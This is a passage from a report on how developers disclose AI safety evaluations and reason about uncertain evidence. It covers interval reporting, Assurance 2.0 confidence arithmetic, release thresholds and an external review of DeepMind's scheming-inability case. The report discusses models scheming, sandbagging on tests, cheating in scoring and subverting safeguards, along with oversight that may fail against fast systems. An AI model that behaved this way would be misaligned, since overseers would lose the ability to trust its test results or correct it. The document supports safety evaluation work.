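### Results published in 2026

Some evaluators already publish enough for an outsider to calculate the uncertainty. AISI, for example, reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had reported only "30%", readers could not have distinguished this result from 30 of 100, which has a much narrower Wilson interval (22% to 40%).

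METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the time horizon under all three treatments of cheating, so readers can see how much the result depended on the scoring rule. None of the intervals in STREAM's examples would show this. METR also disclosed OpenAI's right to review and approve the post. The Network's advice covers such conflicts of interest, but STREAM has no separate criterion for them.

Disclosure can help readers even when the developer's reasoning is weak. Reflection AI's report on Beam gave the group sizes, the number of zero scores and the one outlier in its biology trial, so readers could see that the trial was too small to support the company's conclusion.

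The differing accounts of the biology trials in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview show why STREAM counts only what is in a single document. A reader who combined the accounts could attach the sample size of one trial to the result of another. A summary that named the trial and gave the number of people in each group beside every average would prevent this mistake.

STREAM's first version was not designed for uplift trials like these. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers draw on the CONSORT guidelines, which set out how to report randomised trials in medicine. They also recommend explaining how the evaluators chose the task and whether they consulted subject experts.

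### Objections to fuller disclosure

*Hazardous detail.* A full account of a biology test could reveal which steps matter in making a weapon, and a full account of elicitation could teach attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. Evaluators can deal with this through tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. The AAIMES Network describes three audiences:

- The public learns what the test measures, how evaluators built and validated it, and what the results mean. Evaluators can add synthetic examples in place of dangerous questions.
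- Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can see sensitive questions and methods under suitable controls.
- The developer receives the detailed findings, including weaknesses that it needs to fix.

Under STREAM, a developer may leave out hazardous details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent party who provides a statement for the model report. This is a sensible compromise, but the public has to trust the reviewer. A statement that elicitation "followed best practice" would be nearly worthless if the reviewer had spent only an afternoon checking. The reviewer should therefore state what it saw, how long it had and what it could not check.

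A developer may keep details secret for security or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. But information about uncertainty, such as the size of a test, the number of runs and the width of an interval, would rarely help anyone make a weapon, so a developer that withholds it for security reasons should have to explain why.

Publishing test questions risks contamination, though Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example carries much less risk than publishing a whole benchmark. The AAIMES Network recommends keeping a large share of the questions private, but evaluators still disagree about how large. A gap between a model's scores on the public and private questions can then reveal contamination. Under the EU Code, the developer gives the five samples to the AI Office and not to the public, so they need not leak.

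Safety teams often work against a release date, and a long reporting checklist takes time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues answer that developers can meet many criteria in a few sentences, and supply a three-page template. This answer is convincing for facts the developer already has. Reporting that a test ran once requires no further testing, but running it ten times may be expensive.

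Human baselines cost even more. In STREAM's invented example, 15 experts work for up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. But STREAM does not require a baseline if the developer explains why it has none. Under the Code's recitals, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, the level of detail in reporting should be proportionate to the risk. A small developer whose model is far less capable than existing ones could reasonably report less than a company close to a capability threshold.

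Readers may forget that an interval such as 66% to 74% covers only sampling error, and so think the result is more precise than it is. Omitting the interval does not help, because a score of 70% on its own looks even more precise. Evaluators can better reduce this risk by listing the errors the interval excludes beside it and, where possible, estimating how much each might change the result.

A developer may fill in every box on a checklist without making its argument any stronger, and the AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid templates encourage gaming. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, for example about the expertise of the people who wrote the test items, but readers still have to judge the answers.

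Developers may also object that naming in advance the results that would change their conclusion limits their flexibility, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and may learn something unexpected. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose that developers publish an indicative set of such results without binding themselves to it. A developer could then depart from its plan, but would have to do so openly.

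### A minimum list

A developer that cannot meet all 28 criteria should at least disclose the following for every test that its safety case relies on. It can disclose hazardous items to a trusted reviewer instead of the public.

1. *The claim and the threat it concerns.* This exposes a test that measures something else, such as textbook knowledge offered as evidence about laboratory skill.
2. *The result that would have changed the conclusion, and when the developer chose it.* This exposes a threshold that moved after the score came in.
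3. *The number of questions or tasks, how the developer selected them, and the number of attempts at each.* This exposes a conclusion that rests on a handful of results or on an unusually easy or hard selection.
4. *The score of every complete run.* This exposes a developer that ran the test several times and reported only the lowest score.
5. *An interval, its confidence level, the method, and whether it covers the same questions or similar ones.* This exposes a repeatable score on one set of questions presented as a reliable measure of the wider capability. For a comparison between models, the interval should be for the difference.
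6. *The model version, the active safeguards and the number of refusals.* This exposes refusals counted as inability, and tests of an early version much weaker than the released model.
7. *The prompts, tools, harness and computing budget, and whether performance was still rising at the limit.* This exposes a low score that an attacker could raise by spending a little more.
8. *Who wrote and checked the answer key, and how often graders agreed.* This exposes wrong keys and graders that reject good answers.
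9. *A baseline, with any differences between the conditions for people and for the model.* This exposes a score that sounds low but exceeds that of experts, or a comparison in which the two sides took different tests.
10. *A random sample of complete transcripts.* This exposes crashes, cheating and misread instructions, which an average score conceals.
11. *Errors outside the interval, disagreements among the evaluators, and any financial or contractual ties to the developer.* This exposes a narrow interval around a biased result, and a unanimous conclusion that was not unanimous.

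## Deciding on uncertain evidence

A board deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much confidence to place in the safety case as a whole, but even a full report on every test gives intervals only for single results. If the threat model omits a likely attacker, for example, that omission can matter more than how precise the scores are.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this overall confidence for part of the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases.

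### From separate claims to a whole case

Assurance 2.0 has three stages:

1. *The positive case.* The developer links the evidence to the top claim through logically valid steps, and writes down any assumption a step needs as a side-claim.
2. *The negative case.* The developer and outside challengers search for defeaters. If a defeater holds, the developer has to change the system or the argument.
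3. *Residual doubts.* Someone assesses the risk from any minor doubts that remain, and decides whether to accept it.

Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. A case gets a probability only after it has passed these stages.

That probability describes confidence in the claim, which may itself contain another probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%, where the 99.9% is part of the claim.

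Barrett and colleagues considered the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components. Three are that the developer can detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days, and shut the model down within one day. Another three are side-claims about the evidence for each step, for instance that a shutdown drill represents real conditions. The last is that the steps follow each other without delay.

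Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₇. The product rule multiplies them:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1, which gives a lower bound:

*P* ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]

With invented component probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product rule gives a confidence of about 0.17, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives −0.5, which counts as zero. To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each component needs a probability of about 99.3% under either rule, or about 99.93% if the case has 70 components.

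These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because the rules treat every component as necessary. If detection took two days but revision took only three, the developer would still meet the deadline. The rules also penalise thoroughness, because an author who splits a vague claim into several precise ones adds more doubt to the total. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but two assessors may not make the same corrections.

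Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the results to compare versions of an argument rather than relying on the absolute values. In Barrett and colleagues' example, refuting the concern that new attacks may go unnoticed for weeks raises confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the concern that executives may not follow the shutdown procedure raises it only to 0.20. A safety team could use this comparison to decide which concern to investigate first, even if it trusted none of the three figures.

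Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and 13 had negative views of quantitative methods while one had a positive view. A simpler measure counts how many of the identified doubts, or defeaters, the developer has resolved, so "6|8" means six out of eight. The count is easy to check but gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

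### Dependent components and additional arguments

The product rule assumes that the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts bound holds however the components are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it also assumes independence. The bound is exact when no two components can fail together. Confidence can never exceed the probability of the weakest component. Seven components at 95% therefore give a confidence between 65% and 95%.

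Dependence between the steps can raise or lower the figure. If the same well-run team handles detection, revision and shutdown, the three steps will tend to succeed or fail together, and confidence in the seven-day claim will be higher than the product. If the steps compete for one budget, money spent on detection may weaken the shutdown procedure, and confidence will be lower.

When several arguments support the same claim, as in the multi-legged safety cases described earlier, common causes of failure instead reduce confidence. If two independent arguments are each sufficient to establish the claim, 78% confidence in each gives about 95% confidence in the claim, because both fail only about 5% of the time. If each argument has seven components, each component needs about 96.4% confidence, instead of the 99.3% needed with a single argument. But a single fault with a 5% chance of breaking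 both arguments would use up all the doubt that a 95% target allows.

### Probabilities from language models

To estimate the probabilities of the individual components, Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers changed least.

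The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven a probability between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between four and seven percentage points.

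The method is cheap to run and fairly repeatable, but its answers may still be inaccurate. All 50 experts are the same model, so they share its gaps in knowledge. The weighting favours experts who keep their first answer, even if the others changed theirs for good reasons. Some questions also have no definite answer. For example, "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date or measure, so the forecast can't be scored later the way Metaculus forecasts can.

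The probabilities also have to be precise. Seven components at 98% give an overall confidence of 87%, while seven at 99.3% give 95%, so an assessor has to be able to tell 98% from 99.3%. The panel's answers vary by several points from run to run. By the rule of three, showing that events rated at 99.3% happen that often would take about 430 predictions without a miss. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to supply the probabilities for now, perhaps with help from language models. The models may be more useful for finding defeaters that the developer has missed, because people can check each suggestion.

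### Risk estimates and safety margins in the EU Code

Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's Code of Practice calls for developers to estimate each risk using methods that are at least state of the art, but it does not require a single figure for confidence. Developers may express the result as a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or ranges of probability and damage in euros.

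Verbal estimates are easier to defend than numbers when data are scarce, but they are harder to check. Two developers can both call a risk "moderate" when one means a 1% chance and the other means 10%. A wide numerical range would express the same uncertainty and still let a regulator compare the two estimates.

The safety margin under Measure 4.1 must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

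- *The sources of risk.* The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, for instance through better tools.
- *The assessment.* Evaluators may have done too little elicitation, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- *The safeguards.* Users may get around them or switch them off, and the model may subvert them.

The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify its size. The developer must give details of the margin in its Model Report. The developer must also act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

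The requirement to consider past accuracy is probably the most useful one for deciding how large the margin should be. A developer could check how far scores on its earlier models rose in the six months after release and set a margin at least that large. If it picks a round number instead, a regulator cannot tell whether the margin is large enough.

### A threshold decision, worked through

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can complete a certain cyberattack task at least 20% of the time. The model attempts the task ten times and fails every time. Its measured success rate is zero, but a model with a true rate of 20% would also fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which ten failures would have a probability of 5%:

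(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 26%

The results therefore do not exclude the threshold. Fourteen straight failures would, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%.

The developer could clear the model if its measured success rate is below 20% (a point-estimate rule), or only if the 95% upper bound on that rate is below 20% (an upper-bound rule). The table shows how often each rule would clear models with different true success rates.

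| True success rate | Point estimate, 14 attempts | Upper bound, 14 attempts | Upper bound, 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 97% | 49% | 97% |
| 20% (dangerous) | 45% | 4% | 3% |
| 30% (dangerous) | 16% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

When a model is exactly at the threshold, the point-estimate rule clears it 45% of the time. More attempts would not help much. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a paper on manufacturing quality control, shows that this rate approaches one half as the sample grows.

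With 14 attempts, the upper-bound rule is much safer but holds back half the models with a true rate of 5%. With 60 attempts, it allows up to six successes and clears nearly all models with a true rate of 5%, while still stopping almost every dangerous model. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to test more. A model tested with only ten attempts cannot pass, even with no successes. The developer also has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because five separate series of 14 attempts on a model with a true rate of 20% would have about a 20% chance of producing at least one series without a success.

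The choice between the rules depends on how much harm each error would do. If the developer wrongly clears a model, attackers gain the capability, and the developer cannot take back the weights if it has published them. If it wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, it pays for unnecessary safeguards, loses time and turns away legitimate users, including people who defend networks.

Let *L* be the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and *C* the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Assuming that the safeguards would prevent the loss and would cost little when the model is dangerous, release without them is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below

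*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times *C*, that limit is 1%. With a flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely before testing, 14 straight failures leave a probability of 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, that the true rate is at least 20%. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the model should have safeguards even though it passes the upper-bound rule. Twenty straight failures would bring the probability just below 1%. The usual 95% level is a convention, and a developer should choose a stricter level when the possible harm is very large.

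The safety margin further raises the number of failures needed. If the developer thinks that better elicitation and later upgrades could add ten percentage points to the success rate, the upper bound has to be below 10%, which takes 29 straight failures. Neither the margin nor the extra attempts protect against a fault that makes every attempt fail, such as a broken tool.

### Rulings made under doubt

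OpenAI's decisions on cybersecurity resemble the upper-bound rule. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability as High as a precaution, which it had not done for any earlier model at launch. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it placed Astra at Critical. The August pause shows the advantage of acting while the evidence is uncertain, since OpenAI had controls in place before it reached a firm conclusion.

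Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 was closer to a best estimate. The company judged the model to be below its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2), but acknowledged that this judgement was less clear than before. Under a strict upper-bound rule, that doubt would be a reason to treat the threshold as crossed unless Anthropic could show that it was small.

### Common and statistical thresholds

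Companies also set thresholds for different things. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

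They propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each type of attack, the yearly harm is

*N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that each succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. The harm attributable to AI is the difference between this figure with and without it. Suppose 1,000 attempts a year succeed 2% of the time and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $45 million, so AI adds $25 million. A further factor allows for the form of release, because limited access exposes fewer people to the model's abilities than open weights do.

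This makes the assumptions visible, but many of the inputs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 1% increase could therefore mean anything from $1 billion to $10 billion. They describe their other figures, including success rates and the effect of release conditions, as illustrative. They found the evidence on biological risk too thin to set a number. Their framework is currently more useful for showing auditors which figures a developer lacks than for deciding whether to release a model. For automated AI research, they would instead test whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress.

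*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical threshold for uplift trials. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, count uplift as material if it is statistically significant and of meaningful size. They define in advance who counts as a non-expert and what the attack plans must cover. Each scenario involves a weapon intended to cause at least 100 casualties.

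The researchers tested the framework with three groups of non-experts. One group planned an attack with a model and another planned one without it. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans received ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

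Requiring statistical significance, however, reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, since a small trial can easily miss a large effect. Gupta and colleagues themselves cite a RAND trial of only 15 teams, which found no significant difference in the quality of biological attack plans (*p* = 0.64). A safety case would also need an equivalence test.

The revision test also had no group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time. A control group that spent the second day with only a search engine would separate the effect of the model from the effect of extra time.

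### A review of Google DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how defeaters affect a real argument. The company argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, because a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.

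In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, with little contact with the company. They praised the argument's clear structure and open publication but found important gaps.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
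|---|---|
| The case does not define "severe harm" | A stated scale of harm, with reasons for choosing it |
| "Internal deployment" could mean one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees | A description of the system, its tools, its users and the oversight of each use |
| Severe harm may not require exceptional stealth | Detailed threat modelling and worked examples |
| The model may have sandbagged, and the tests are narrow and overlap | Checks for sandbagging, and more varied tests under realistic conditions |
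| Human oversight may fail against fast systems that produce a lot of output | A description of the oversight, and trials of how often it catches planted faults |
| The company is trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on | Observable conditions under which the case would lapse |

The doubt about stealth is the most damaging, because better test scores cannot remove it. If the model has a 10% chance of having each ability, independently of the other, it has a 1% chance of having both. But if there is also a 20% chance that severe harm does not require both, the product rule gives a confidence of 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. Perfect tests would raise this only to 80%.

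To support this doubt, the reviewers cite two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change passed ordinary checks without any stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can cause harm on that scale. A saboteur would still have to get such a change approved, which may take less skill than the safety case assumes.

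The reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. They did not quantify this support, because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also gave no overall confidence figure, since Assurance 2.0 calls for one only after the developer has dealt with the defeaters.

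Some of the reviewers' demands are hard to meet. They criticise the lack of proof that the model did not sandbag, but developers can currently offer, at most, their methods' record of detecting planted examples of sandbagging. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a release decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it only as research.

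The review took about four person-months, which covered one round of criticism and no reply from the company. A developer that wants to answer its reviewers before release would have to involve them well before testing ends. The reviewers could start with the definition of harm, the description of the system and the threat model, which don't depend on the final scores.
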